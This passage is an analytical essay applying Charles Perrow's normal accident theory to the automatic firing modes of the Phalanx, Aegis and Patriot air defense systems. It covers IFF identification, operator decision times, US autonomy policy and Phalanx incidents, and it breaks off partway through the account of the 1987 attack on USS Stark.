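# Automatic engagement modes in air and missile defense: complexity, coupling and the role of operators

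## How an air defense engagement works and how Perrow classifies risky systems

Air and missile defense is the use of guns, missiles and electronic equipment to stop aircraft, missiles, rockets and drones before they arrive. Much of this equipment can work with very little human help. Phalanx is a radar-directed gun that defends a single ship at close range, Aegis is the combat system of US Navy cruisers and destroyers, and Patriot is the US Army's long-range missile battery. Each can find, classify and fire on a target, and the mode the crew selects determines how much of this a person must approve. In an automatic mode, the system fires on targets that meet its criteria unless a person stops it. In a semi-automatic mode, it finds and ranks targets but fires only when a person approves. Armed forces want automatic modes because a fast, low missile may give a crew a minute or less to respond.

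Some air and missile defense systems have shot down friendly or civilian aircraft. In 1984 the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems have accidents because of how their parts fit together. Investigators usually look for a failed part or a person's mistake, and in these systems, he argued, they miss the cause. His theory of normal accidents concerns systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and nobody can easily see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little room to stop. Perrow held that a system with both properties will sooner or later have an accident that no one foresaw. Applying his theory to air defense requires knowing what happens between the first radar echo and the explosion.

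### From first echo to assessment

The U.S. Army's (2020) field manual on air and missile defense operations divides the work into six steps: surveil, detect, track and identify, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon, engage, and assess. The other services use different names for much the same actions. A single aircraft flying toward a defended port can serve as an example.

A radar sweeps the sky with short pulses of radio energy. When a pulse bounces off an object, the delay before the echo returns gives the distance, and the direction of the beam gives the bearing. This is called a detection, and at this stage the object could be almost anything. A computer then joins successive echoes into a track, a record of the object's position, course, identity and track number.

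A radar can lose track of an aircraft. The Office of Technology Assessment (1993) pointed out in *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, part of a study for the US Congress, that two aircraft flying close together can merge on a radar and that an aircraft can disappear behind a mountain. When a separate echo reappears, the radar cannot show where it took off, so a crew that had watched it leave an enemy airfield loses its best evidence that the aircraft is hostile.

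The next step is classification, which means working out what kind of object it is. An ordinary radar shows an airplane as a blob without wings or tail, because its pulse lasts about a microsecond, in which time radio waves travel 300 meters. Speed, height and flight path give clues. Some radars also pick up the small frequency shift that spinning fan blades add to the echo, which should at least separate fighters from transports. But this method identifies only the engine, and the Office of Technology Assessment noted that the Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport use the same one.

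Identification classifies an object as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. It depends heavily on IFF (identification friend or foe), which sends a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically.

The system then estimates what the aircraft is heading for and when it will get there, and pairs it with a launcher. A person with engagement authority, the right to order or permit firing, decides whether to fire by applying the rules of engagement, the orders on when and against what a unit may fire. In a semi-automatic mode, that person decides about each aircraft individually. In an automatic mode, the person has mostly decided in advance by choosing the mode and its criteria, and can then only object to a particular engagement.

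After launch, a Patriot missile relies on the battery's radar during its flight, whereas the shoulder-fired Stinger homes on its target by itself. Finally, the crew or the system assesses the result. The U.S. Army lists several methods of fire, which differ in how long the unit can wait for this assessment before firing again. With "shoot-look-shoot", the unit fires once, checks the result, and fires again only if the target survives and time permits. With "ripple" fire, it launches two or more missiles at set intervals, so the second may launch before anyone knows the result of the first.

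The whole sequence may take only a few seconds. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Avoiding Fratricide* (1993), the general chapter of the same study, describes it as a chain of events that correct information can interrupt at any point. Fratricide is a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. In the incidents the office reviewed, mechanical malfunction alone caused very little of it, and almost always someone had attacked deliberately but chosen the wrong target. The office also noted that shooters using older weapons could sometimes stop in time if they quickly realized their mistake, whereas the first shot from a modern weapon is often fatal.

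### What a missing IFF reply means

An IFF interrogator's antenna is mounted with the radar antenna so that both point the same way. When the radar detects an object, the interrogator sends coded pulses toward it at 1.03 gigahertz. The transponder, a radio aboard the aircraft, detects the type of query from the pattern of the pulses and replies in all directions at 1.09 gigahertz. The equipment matches the direction of the reply to the direction of the radar echo and shows the reply on the radar display.

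Queries come in several kinds, called modes, which are unrelated to the weapons' firing modes. A Mode 3 query is two pulses 8 microseconds apart. Military aircraft and civilian airliners both answer it with one of 4,096 possible codes. Two pulses 21 microseconds apart are a request for altitude. Mode 4 is military and encrypted, and a transponder ignores any Mode 4 query that lacks the right code. Mode 5 is its more secure successor.

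Radar gives the position and movement of anything that reflects radio waves, friendly or not, while IFF identifies only aircraft that reply. A valid encrypted reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a harmless aircraft may be silent for many reasons. Its transponder may be broken, or an enemy may be jamming the signal. An allied aircraft may lack the equipment; in 1993 few US allies used the American system widely. Civilian airliners cannot answer encrypted military queries.

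Pilots also switch their transponders off. Several who had flown in Vietnam told the Office of Technology Assessment that they did so as soon as they entered enemy airspace, because they feared that a query, even a friendly one, would trigger a reply and give away their position. Their fear was reasonable, but switching the transponders off also removed the protection the devices were meant to provide.

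How likely it is that an aircraft is hostile when it fails to answer an identification query depends on how many friendly and hostile aircraft are flying. Suppose that 190 friendly and 10 hostile aircraft are in the air, and that one in ten of the friendly aircraft and all of the hostile ones fail to answer. Then 19 of the 29 silent aircraft, or about two in three, are friendly. These numbers are invented, but the Office of Technology Assessment made the same point about wars in which the United States dominates the sky. It said that an unidentified aircraft in such a war is probably American or allied, and that a failure to reply would probably not justify firing.

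Engineers have partly addressed this problem. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, from the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), describes a "lethal interrogation" that a shooter sends just before releasing a weapon, as a last attempt to get a reply. It is meant to work even when the target's transponder is on standby, but it cannot get a reply if the transponder is broken or absent. An interviewee in Breaking Defense's *Just Like Top Gun* (2020) said that firing requires two separate findings, a "lack of friendly" and a "positive hostile".

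Whether a crew really waits for both depends on its rules of engagement, so crews with the same equipment may treat the same silent aircraft differently. The rules depend on whether it would be worse to mistake a friend for an enemy or an enemy for a friend. Near an aircraft carrier, mistaking an enemy for a friend could lead to the loss of the ship, so in wartime, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, the US Navy required an approaching aircraft to show that it was friendly or at least no threat. Defenders of a wide area, with more layers of defense behind them, could treat an unknown aircraft as possibly friendly until they had evidence against it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) leaves this decision to the commander, who may accept less certain identification, and a higher risk of hitting friends, when many aircraft and cruise missiles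 attack at once.

### Perrow's two dimensions

The engagement sequence is linear on paper, which makes the system look simple, but Perrow's theory concerns the features of a system that such a sequence omits. *Normal Accidents* (1984, reissued 1999), the book that introduced the theory, treats complexity and coupling as independent dimensions, so a system can be complex without being tightly coupled, or tightly coupled without being complex.

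A system is linear, in Perrow's sense, when its parts interact in expected and visible sequences. It is complex when parts also interact outside those sequences. Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, his later encyclopedia entry on the theory, lists eight marks of complexity. Four of them matter most for air defense:

- **Common-mode connections.** One component serves several others, so its failure reaches all of them at once. A radar that both searches the sky and guides missiles is a connection of this kind.
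- **Feedback loops.** The output of one part returns to affect an earlier part. Perrow's example is a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another.
- **Indirect information.** Operators read instruments because they cannot observe the process itself. An air defense crew at night sees a symbol and a few numbers, never the airplane.
- **Multiple, interacting controls.** Changing one setting alters what other settings do.

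The remaining features are physical closeness of parts, interconnected subsystems, few possible substitutions, and limited understanding of the process. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, explains why such features are a particular problem for operators. When a system has many common-mode connections, a crew cannot easily tell which component has gone wrong. Feedback loops can go unnoticed for a time because operators can only infer them, and may not think to look for a loop that is missing from their mental picture of the system.

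Linear systems have the opposite features, such as parts kept well apart and controls that each do one thing. Air defenders have sometimes deliberately made their operations more linear. For years they gave surface-to-air missiles their own strips of airspace and kept friendly aircraft out, except in certain corridors, so that a crew could treat anything inside a strip as hostile. Patriot's range was so long that this arrangement would have left little airspace in Europe for fighters alone, and by 1993 the US services were testing zones in which missiles and fighters would operate together. In Perrow's terms, they were giving up segregation, and they would need better identification to compensate.

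Coupling describes how much slack a system has. Perrow describes a tightly coupled system as one in which the process cannot wait, the steps must follow one order, and only one method reaches the goal, with little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. Its only backups and substitutes are those the designers built in, whereas people in a loosely coupled system can also improvise them.

Crossing the two dimensions gives a chart with four quadrants. Perrow's own civilian examples fill them:

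| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear power plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

When part of a dam fails, engineers can understand what is happening but may be unable to stop it. A breakdown in the middle of an assembly line does not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end, and the line can stop until it is repaired. A university has many unplanned interactions and, in Perrow's view, benefits from them. It can also find another teacher or delay a bad decision. A nuclear plant has unexpected interactions, like a university, and leaves little time to intervene, like a dam.

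Systems can move on Perrow's chart. He thought that separation rules and narrow routes had somewhat loosened the coupling in air traffic control, and that most risky systems drift toward safer quadrants over time. He also warned that systems can move the other way, because alarms and backups are themselves parts that add complexity and can create new kinds of accident.

### Three Mile Island and the two kinds of accident

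Perrow developed the theory from the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. Scharre (2016) describes how the accident began in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. Water from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that the reactor needed for cooling. Emergency pumps started automatically, but someone had left a valve in the emergency line closed, and a repair tag for different equipment hid the light that indicated this. The reactor shut down automatically, but its core kept producing heat while both cooling systems were out of action.

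A relief valve then opened to release the pressure, as it should have, but stuck open. The indicator on the control panel showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Coolant drained away while they cut back the emergency water supply, as they had been trained to do. Perrow counts four failures, three of which had happened before. Operators could have easily handled any one of the four on its own. More than half of the core melted. Perrow credits a newcomer who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest.

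Perrow calls this a normal accident, or system accident, in which several failures, perhaps all small, interact in a way that no one anticipated. By "normal" he means inevitable, and such accidents can be very rare. Component failure accidents are far more common and can be just as deadly. In these, one or more failures cause harm in a way that people could expect, as when a dam gives way. Better parts, training or management can in principle prevent component failures, while a system accident calls for a simpler or more loosely coupled design.

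Perrow's definition of a system accident is narrower than the popular one. He writes that in a true system accident, no designer, manager or operator did anything seriously wrong. He therefore excludes the *Challenger* explosion, the Bhopal gas leak, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and Chernobyl, because people in each case made large and avoidable mistakes. A shootdown that resulted from a fault the manufacturer already knew about would not qualify either, however complicated the weapon.

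Perrow also distrusts how investigators reach their conclusions. They tend to blame operators first, because a finding of operator error means nobody has to redesign the system. When they find that certain conditions preceded an accident, they rarely check how many other plants had the same conditions and ran safely. Both habits may also affect the evidence about a weapon when it comes from the military service that owns it.

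*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* calls Perrow's theory needlessly pessimistic about what safety engineering can do. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a short commentary on his book, raises the more basic reservation that complexity and tight coupling are lasting states of a system, which cannot produce an accident without a trigger. For a weapon, the trigger might be a damaged transponder or an airliner off its usual route. Complexity and coupling then determine whether the problem spreads.

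### Who should be in control

Perrow argued that complex interactions and tight coupling require conflicting kinds of management. When interactions are complex, workers need local discretion, because only the people closest to the equipment can make sense of small failures that combine in odd ways. Tight coupling requires central control, because the process is fast and follows a fixed sequence, and only people at the top of the organization see all of it. A system with both properties needs both arrangements, and Perrow doubted that any organization could provide them together. He saw no clear solution short of massive redesign, which would make the system less efficient.

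Air defense had this problem by the early 1990s. The US Air Force, which typically set the rules of engagement for Patriot in joint operations, wanted positive identification of an enemy before a battery fired on an aircraft. The batteries could not make that identification themselves and depended on higher headquarters, which had a wider view. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that in a large battle the traffic could saturate the data links, and the identifications would arrive late. The US Army now describes a chain of commanders who can each authorize an engagement, and asks them to delegate that authority to the lowest level possible. This saves time, but it gives the decision to crews who may know little about what is flying outside their own radar's view unless they get that information over the network.

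### Placing these weapons on the chart

Perrow lists "weapon systems" among the complex and tightly coupled, but does not distinguish between weapons or between their modes. A gun that guards one ship may well belong in a different place in his classification from a network of ships, aircraft and batteries that share their tracks. This raises the question of whether these weapons are linear or complex, and the answer could change when a crew switches modes or joins a data link.

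Scharre thinks an operator adds slack when they must approve each shot, because the machine stops and waits, and the operator can refuse the next shot if the machine has begun to pick wrong targets. An operator who only supervises has to notice that something is wrong, work out what, and act while the machine keeps going. In both cases, the useful measure is decision time, the interval between a target's appearance on the display and the last moment at which the operator can usefully approve or stop the shot.

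The time available for an engagement varies widely with the target's speed and its distance when it appears. An aircraft that appears at 50 kilometers and flies at 250 meters per second takes 200 seconds to arrive, while a missile that appears at 15 kilometers and flies at 600 meters per second takes 25. The defender must fire well before either arrives, so how tightly coupled the engagement is depends partly on the target. The weapon's range also matters. In US air defense training, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, crews of the shortest-range weapons made identification errors most often because they could not engage a jet until it was very close.

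The chart cannot settle either question by measurement, because its axes have no units and Perrow placed each system by judgment. Informed people can apply the same two ideas to the same events and classify them differently. UNIDIR uses Chernobyl and the loss of two space shuttles to illustrate that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems, although Perrow had concluded that neither Chernobyl nor *Challenger* was a system accident. Perrow cites one attempt, by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker, to measure complexity and coupling in the petroleum industry. Its results supported him, but he mentions nothing comparable for weapons. Placing Phalanx to the left of Aegis on the chart therefore requires saying which of the marks one system has and the other lacks.

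## What the automatic modes of Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot do

### Phalanx

Phalanx is the most self-contained of the three weapons. Its six-barreled 20-millimeter gun, search radar, track radar and most of its electronics share one mount on the ship's deck. The mount needs little from the ship beyond electricity and cooling water. The gun is meant to destroy anti-ship missiles that have got past every other defense. By 2007 the navies of 22 countries had about 900 Phalanx systems, according to *Description for Phalanx* on NavWeaps, an online reference work on naval guns.

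In automatic control, Phalanx carries out every step of an engagement. The search radar sweeps the sky, and the computer picks out objects that could be attacking the ship. In Block 1, the version that entered service in 1988, the system ranks the first six threats at about 9,100 meters and engages at about 3,600 meters. The track radar aims the gun. After firing, the computer assesses whether the target is still a threat, ceases fire and moves to the next target.

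Phalanx has no IFF interrogator of its own. Its computer classifies an object by its movement, chiefly its speed and whether its course could bring it to the ship. A friendly jet flying low and fast toward the ship can meet the same criteria as a missile. *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)*, a technical summary from the Federation of American Scientists, lists high-speed, low-level aircraft among the gun's intended targets. The crew must therefore protect friendly aircraft by choosing the right setting before one arrives.

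While the gun fires, the radar tracks both the target and the outgoing shells. The computer compares the two and corrects the aim, which FAS calls closed-loop fire control. No person could make these corrections by hand. The gun fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second. A shell leaves the barrel at 1,113 meters per second and takes at least 1.3 seconds to reach the maximum effective range of 1,490 meters. At that rate of fire, the gun has fired about 100 shells before the radar can measure the first miss at that distance.

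The feedback loop in Phalanx should hardly count as a mark of complexity, even though feedback loops are on Perrow's list. The problems UNIDIR describes come from loops that operators fail to notice, whereas the designers built this one deliberately, it does one thing, and it ends when the firing ends.

The crew can choose from three main settings. In automatic, the gun fires without approval. In manual, the system still searches, tracks and aims, but the gun fires only when an operator presses a button. Hold-fire stops the gun from firing while the radars keep tracking, and is the most direct form of the "manual override" that FAS mentions.

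The Phalanx operator has little information about the target. Early mountings needed three sailors, and later ones may have a single person at a monitoring station, reading the target's range, bearing and speed from a panel. Phalanx gave its operator no picture of the target until Block 1B, which became operational in 2000, added an infrared camera.

A Phalanx operator can prevent a burst or cut it short, but cannot stop rounds already fired. The naval version fires solid metal penetrators, and any that miss keep going until they hit the water or something else. When the gun points up at 45 degrees, they can travel 5,500 meters, almost four times the effective range. The US Army's land version, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, uses explosive shells that destroy themselves in the air to protect people underneath.

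Phalanx has also become less self-contained. Early versions had no link to the rest of the ship's self-defense equipment. Block 1A introduced a basic link that lets the RAM missile engage targets Phalanx has detected. FAS describes a later upgrade, Baseline 2C, in which the ship's command system controls the gun's sensors, its mode and the rules it follows. The land version takes warnings from two other radars. Once another computer can change the gun's mode or send it targets, a fault elsewhere can affect the gun. It can then behave unexpectedly in more ways than a gun that works alone, and the crew has more places to look for the cause.

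### Aegis

Aegis runs the air defense of a whole ship. Its main radar, the SPY-1 on most ships, searches in all directions, tracks aircraft and missiles, and communicates with the ship's own interceptors in flight. Unlike Phalanx, Aegis also has a means of identifying the objects it tracks. Its computers combine radar tracks with IFF replies and with tracks that other ships and aircraft send over data links. Officers in the windowless combat information center see the tracked objects as symbols on displays and can select one to read its speed, height and identity.

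How much Aegis does automatically depends on doctrine statements, rules that the crew writes in advance. Each statement pairs a set of conditions with an action. To take an invented example, a crew might have Aegis engage any track that has no friendly identity, flies below 100 meters at more than 250 meters per second, is closing on the ship and is within 20 kilometers. Aegis checks every track against the statement only after the crew activates it.

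Scharre has described four settings for Aegis. In Manual, people carry out the engagement themselves. Semi-Auto automates part of the work. Auto SM, named after the Standard Missile, automates more of it, but it is still a semi-automatic mode because a person has to act before a missile is fired. Auto-Special is the only setting in which Aegis fires without further approval, and the crew can still intervene to stop it. Different doctrine statements can apply different settings. A ship may have Auto-Special active against low, fast missiles from one direction while an officer has to act before it fires at any other track, so it may make little sense to describe the whole ship as being in one mode.

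The crew can deactivate a statement, cancel the engagement of a single track, or turn a key that blocks all launches. Their options after launch depend on the missile. The SM-2 needs the ship to illuminate the target with a radar beam in the last seconds of flight, so the crew can make it miss by withholding the beam. The newer SM-6 has its own radar seeker and can finish its flight without the ship's beam.

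Doctrine statements give a crew much finer control over automatic fire than the three settings of Phalanx. They also introduce one of Perrow's marks of complexity, controls that interact. Suppose that one statement makes the system label as hostile any aircraft that comes from a certain coast and does not answer IFF, and that another makes it engage hostile aircraft within 30 kilometers. Each is reasonable on its own, but with both active, the system would engage an airliner from that coast with a broken transponder once it came within range. A crew will probably notice this if it has only two statements, but may miss it if it has a dozen, some of them inherited from an earlier watch.

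However, the statements are explicit, so a crew can read them and test them on simulated tracks before the ship enters a dangerous area, which nobody can do with an officer's snap judgment under attack. Whether they make Aegis more complex in practice probably depends on how many are active at once and how carefully the crew checks the combinations.

### Patriot

A Patriot battery consists of one radar, a control station in a truck-mounted shelter, and several launchers. The radar searches for targets, tracks them and supports the missiles in flight. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes two operating modes that differ more than their names suggest.

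Hawley considers semi-automatic mode a small step beyond Hawk, Patriot's predecessor, because an operator still has to authorize each engagement. Automatic mode was a much bigger change. In both modes, operators see each track as a symbol on their consoles, along with the computer's classification of it. They can query the system about a classification, and instructors have taught them how since 2003.

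A systems engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, the first operational US anti-ballistic missile system, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once Safeguard's crew gave approval, the computer fought the battle more or less alone. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for a weapon that had to stop a first salvo of nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where commanders would tolerate almost any risk of error. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in more crowded and ambiguous airspace, where the computer is much more likely to misclassify a track.

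One engineer's remark is weak evidence for this ancestry, and Hawley does not document how much of the old logic survived. Hawley's criticism of Patriot's automatic mode does not depend on that ancestry. He calls it a mostly "all-or-none operating mode" with few "decision leverage points", places where an operator can influence how the system chooses and carries out engagements. Operators can let the process run or halt it, but can do little in between. An Aegis crew can at least narrow the conditions for automatic fire beforehand.

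Development studies in which Hawley took part indicated that Patriot's automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft because its logic was "brittle", or unreliable in unusual and ambiguous situations. When the US Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it instructed crews in its guidance not to use the mode.

That changed after the Army began upgrading Patriot in 1988 to engage short-range ballistic missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode to fire at Iraqi Scuds. Even Hawley, a persistent critic of automatic mode, accepts that such engagements need more automation than semi-automatic mode provides, because the intercept is too fast and complicated for a person to take part in each step.

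A battery can be in automatic mode for ballistic missiles while aircraft still require approval. The computer's classification then determines both what an object is taken to be and whether anyone must approve the shot. If the computer mistakes an aircraft for a ballistic missile, the aircraft becomes a target and also loses the protection of human approval. In Perrow's terms, this is a common-mode connection, because one component serves two functions that ought to check each other.

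Launchers have their own states, separate from the system's mode. A launcher in ready can fire at once, while one in standby cannot fire until someone returns it to ready. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders apparently wanted targets checked again before any shot, so they had crews put the launchers in standby and leave the system in automatic. The computer continued to process targets, but the launchers could not fire.

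With this combination, "Bring your launchers to ready", which sounds like a command to prepare, amounted to an order to shoot if the computer already had a target that met its criteria. The first launcher to return to ready would then fire. In April 2003 an officer gave the command without intending to fire.

The operator can still abort the missile after launch but has little time to do so, and the missile becomes more independent as it nears the target. Patriot's PAC-3 missile turns on its own seeker during the approach and destroys its target by colliding with it. If the track was false, the seeker may find another object nearby.

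### How many seconds the operator has

The horizon limits how far away a ship's radar can detect a low-flying missile. Allowing for the slight bending of radar waves around the Earth, the maximum detection range in kilometers is about 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the antenna and missile heights in meters. With an antenna 16 meters above the sea and a missile at 4 meters, the range is 4.12 × (4 + 2), or about 25 kilometers. A missile flying at 300 meters per second, somewhat below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 83 seconds. If waves, rain or a nearby coast hide the missile until it is 2 kilometers away, the ship has about 7 seconds before it arrives.

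The decision time differs from both figures because the ship has to fire early enough for the interceptor to reach the missile. Suppose the computer needs 5 seconds to build a track, the interceptor averages 900 meters per second, and it must hit the missile at least 5 kilometers from the ship. The interceptor needs 5.6 seconds to fly those 5 kilometers, so it must launch by the time the missile is 6.7 kilometers away. The missile takes 61 seconds to get from 25 kilometers to that point, which leaves the operator 56 seconds to decide after the computer has built the track.

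If the crew wants time to check the result and fire again, it must fire the first shot sooner. Allowing 5 seconds for the check reduces decision time to 42 seconds. The missile's speed has a larger effect, and against a missile flying at 900 meters per second, the operator has only 12 seconds to decide on a single shot.

Phalanx Block 1 ranks targets at 9,100 meters and engages them at 3,600 meters. A missile flying at 300 meters per second covers the distance between these points in 18 seconds, which is how long an operator has to prevent the first burst in automatic mode. A friendly jet at 250 meters per second would leave 22 seconds. In manual mode, the operator could wait 24 seconds, until the missile is about 1,900 meters away, and still fire in time for the shells to meet it at 1,490 meters. If a missile first appears at 2 kilometers, the operator would have almost no time to fire manually,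 so only automatic mode would be useful.

In 2003, Iraq was under a United Nations limit of 150 kilometers on the range of its ballistic missiles. Ignoring air resistance and the time the engine burns, a missile on its most efficient path takes √(2*R*/*g*) seconds to fly a distance *R*, where *g* is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 meters per second squared. A 150-kilometer flight takes about 175 seconds, and a 600-kilometer flight, like those of Iraq's modified Scuds in 1991, takes about 350. If the battery needs 45 seconds to get a firm track and the interceptor needs 30 seconds to reach its target, the operators have about 100 seconds in the 150-kilometer case.

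| Target and defense | Time until arrival | Decision time |
|---|---|---|
| Missile at 300 m/s, detected at 25 km; Aegis, one shot | 83 s | 56 s |
| The same, with time for a second shot | 83 s | 42 s |
| Missile at 900 m/s, detected at 25 km; Aegis, one shot | 28 s | 12 s |
| Missile at 300 m/s, ranked at 9.1 km; Phalanx, automatic | 30 s | 18 s |
| Missile at 300 m/s, detected at 2 km; Phalanx | 7 s | Almost none |
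| Ballistic missile with a range of 150 km; Patriot | 175 s | 100 s |

The ballistic missile leaves the most time, which is odd because ballistic missiles were the reason for using Patriot's automatic mode. Part of the explanation is that carrying out an intercept and approving one are different tasks. Hawley is surely right that no person can work out when and where to meet a falling warhead. But a system could do that calculation and still wait for someone to approve the intercept, and against a single missile from 150 kilometers away there would probably be time.

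But if four missiles arrive together and one person has to consider each in turn, 100 seconds become 25 per missile, and the 56 seconds in the Aegis example become 14. Attacks like this are the best argument for automatic modes, and US policy makes an exception for them.

### What US policy allows

The main US policy on these modes is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The department defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once someone has activated it. The definition includes systems that an operator can override, so Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot all fall under it when they are in automatic mode. (Autonomous battery operation is unrelated. British and US air defenders use that term for a battery that works without its higher headquarters, whether or not it fires automatically.)

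Most autonomous weapon systems need the approval of three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces field them. The department exempts a weapon from this review if an operator supervises it and it selects and engages "materiel targets", which broadly means equipment rather than people. The weapon must also be used for local defense against attacks that are time-critical or numerous enough that they could saturate the defenders, and it must protect an installation, vehicle, ship or aircraft with people in it. The exemption extends to networked defense, even when the weapon is not located at the installation it protects.

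An exempt weapon skips only the senior review. It must still pass realistic tests and a legal review, and its design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its displays must show clearly which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will. The department also requires tests of each new or revised "operating state", and may also require tests of the whole system when the ways of moving between states change. Patriot illustrates the need for these tests, because automatic mode and standby launchers were both familiar settings, but combining them changed the effect of an existing command.

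The conditions leave open two questions that matter for air defense. The first is whether a crewed aircraft counts as materiel, a term the directive leaves to a separate military dictionary to define. The second is how much time operators must have to intervene. The department defines an operator-supervised system as one designed to let operators intervene and terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but it sets no minimum time. An operator with 56 seconds might manage this. It is hard to see how anyone could with 7 seconds, yet the exemption applies most clearly to such "time-critical" attacks.

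Critics doubt that such requirements mean much in practice. According to Hawley, US air and missile defense was under a similar requirement for "positive human control" for about 20 years, but nobody clearly defined the term and it had little effect on how the Army developed or used the weapons. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued the automated features of 28 air defense systems and concluded that operators had moved from active control to passive supervision. They argue that decades of using the systems this way have made a smaller human role seem normal.

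The US government defended the vague wording in 2016, telling the United Nations that the right level of judgment varies with the situation, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. That is reasonable for a policy that covers everything from a ship's gun to a drone, but a commander cannot tell from the directive alone whether a particular setting leaves the operator enough time. The article also notes that some weapons can work fully autonomously but are fielded as semi-autonomous purely as a matter of policy. Patriot was one of these in its early years, when it already had an automatic mode and only guidance kept crews from using it.

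On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that this put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security, and was due by September 3. The terms described here are those of January 2023, and a reissued directive may have changed them.

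Friendly fire is part of the dispute over the update. US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the department to ask how the new version would prevent autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from attacking US troops, and warned that an adversary might manipulate hastily fielded systems into doing so. The Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft defense bill that would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

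### The coupling built into each mode

Perrow's first test of coupling is whether a process can be delayed. By that test, the automatic modes are more tightly coupled by design than modes that need approval, even if the same person watches the same screen in both.

If the track is a friendly aircraft, a semi-automatic mode gives the crew slack, because a delay does no harm and the safest response to doubt is to hold fire. If the track is a missile, the same delay may lead to the loss of the ship. An approval step therefore loosens the coupling between a mistaken classification and a shot, but not between an incoming missile and its impact. A single position on Perrow's chart can mislead because manual mode gives a crew more protection against fratricide but less against the enemy.

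| Weapon and mode | If nobody acts | Last chance to stop a mistaken shot |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, manual | No shot | Before the shells leave the gun |
| Phalanx, automatic | The gun fires | Before the shells leave the gun |
| Aegis, Manual to Auto SM | No shot | In flight, depending on the missile |
| Aegis, Auto-Special | A missile launches | In flight, depending on the missile |
| Patriot, semi-automatic | No shot | In flight |
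| Patriot, automatic, launchers ready | A missile launches | In flight |
| Patriot, automatic, launchers in standby | No shot | In flight, once a launcher returns to ready |

Phalanx in automatic mode is the most tightly coupled of these. It has the least time to respond, it uses one method in one fixed order, and nobody can stop its shells once fired. It also has little slack in ammunition, since a full Block 1 magazine of 1,550 rounds lasts about 21 seconds at the top rate of fire and takes minutes to reload. But the gun has the fewest parts and connections, at least when it works alone, so its automatic mode belongs near Perrow's dam, which is tightly coupled but has mostly visible interactions.

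Aegis in Auto-Special is also tightly coupled, though somewhat less than Phalanx, because it engages targets farther out and the crew may be able to stop a missile after launching it. It is more complex than Phalanx because its doctrine statements can interact and it depends on tracks from elsewhere. If the crew writes the doctrine conditions well, it can confine the tight coupling to a narrow class of targets.

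Patriot in automatic mode gives its operators fewer ways to restrict it, and its classification of a track can determine whether anyone has to approve the shot. Putting the launchers in standby restores slack only at the last step, because the computer has already classified the target and prepared to engage it. Returning a launcher to ready therefore removes all of the slack at once.

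## Incident reports on Phalanx, from USS Stark to the Red Sea

If Phalanx belongs near dams on Perrow's chart, investigators should be able to trace its accidents step by step without finding interactions that surprised everyone. Four incidents allow a rough check, though they are famous cases and not a representative sample. The public evidence ranges from a full naval investigation for USS Stark to a few remarks by officials for USS Gravely.

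| Ship and year | State of the gun | Trigger | Human action | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Stark, 1987 | Stand-by | Two missiles from an Iraqi jet | Nobody readied the gun or turned the ship | 37 dead, 21 wounded |
| USS Jarrett, 1991 | Automatic | A radar decoy from USS Missouri | The crew had selected automatic beforehand | About four hits on Missouri, no casualties |
| Yūgiri, 1996 | Probably manual | A US jet towing a practice target | An officer ordered fire too early | Jet lost, two aviators injured |
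| USS Gravely, 2024 | Undisclosed | A Houthi missile | Undisclosed | None |

### USS Stark

On the evening of May 17, 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Iraq was at war with Iran, and the US Navy did not regard Iraqi aircraft as enemies. Both missiles hit, 37 sailors died, and Stark never fired a weapon. *Remembering the attack on the USS Stark* (Crane, 2019) gives the Navy's count of the wounded as 21. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp investigated the attack, and the Department of the Navy (2018) later released his findings with most of his opinions blacked out.

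Phalanx was in stand-by throughout the attack and could not fire until someone switched it to manual or automatic. Its operator had gone to the toilet 19 minutes before the first hit. The senior technician on watch had given permission, but neither told the officer in charge.

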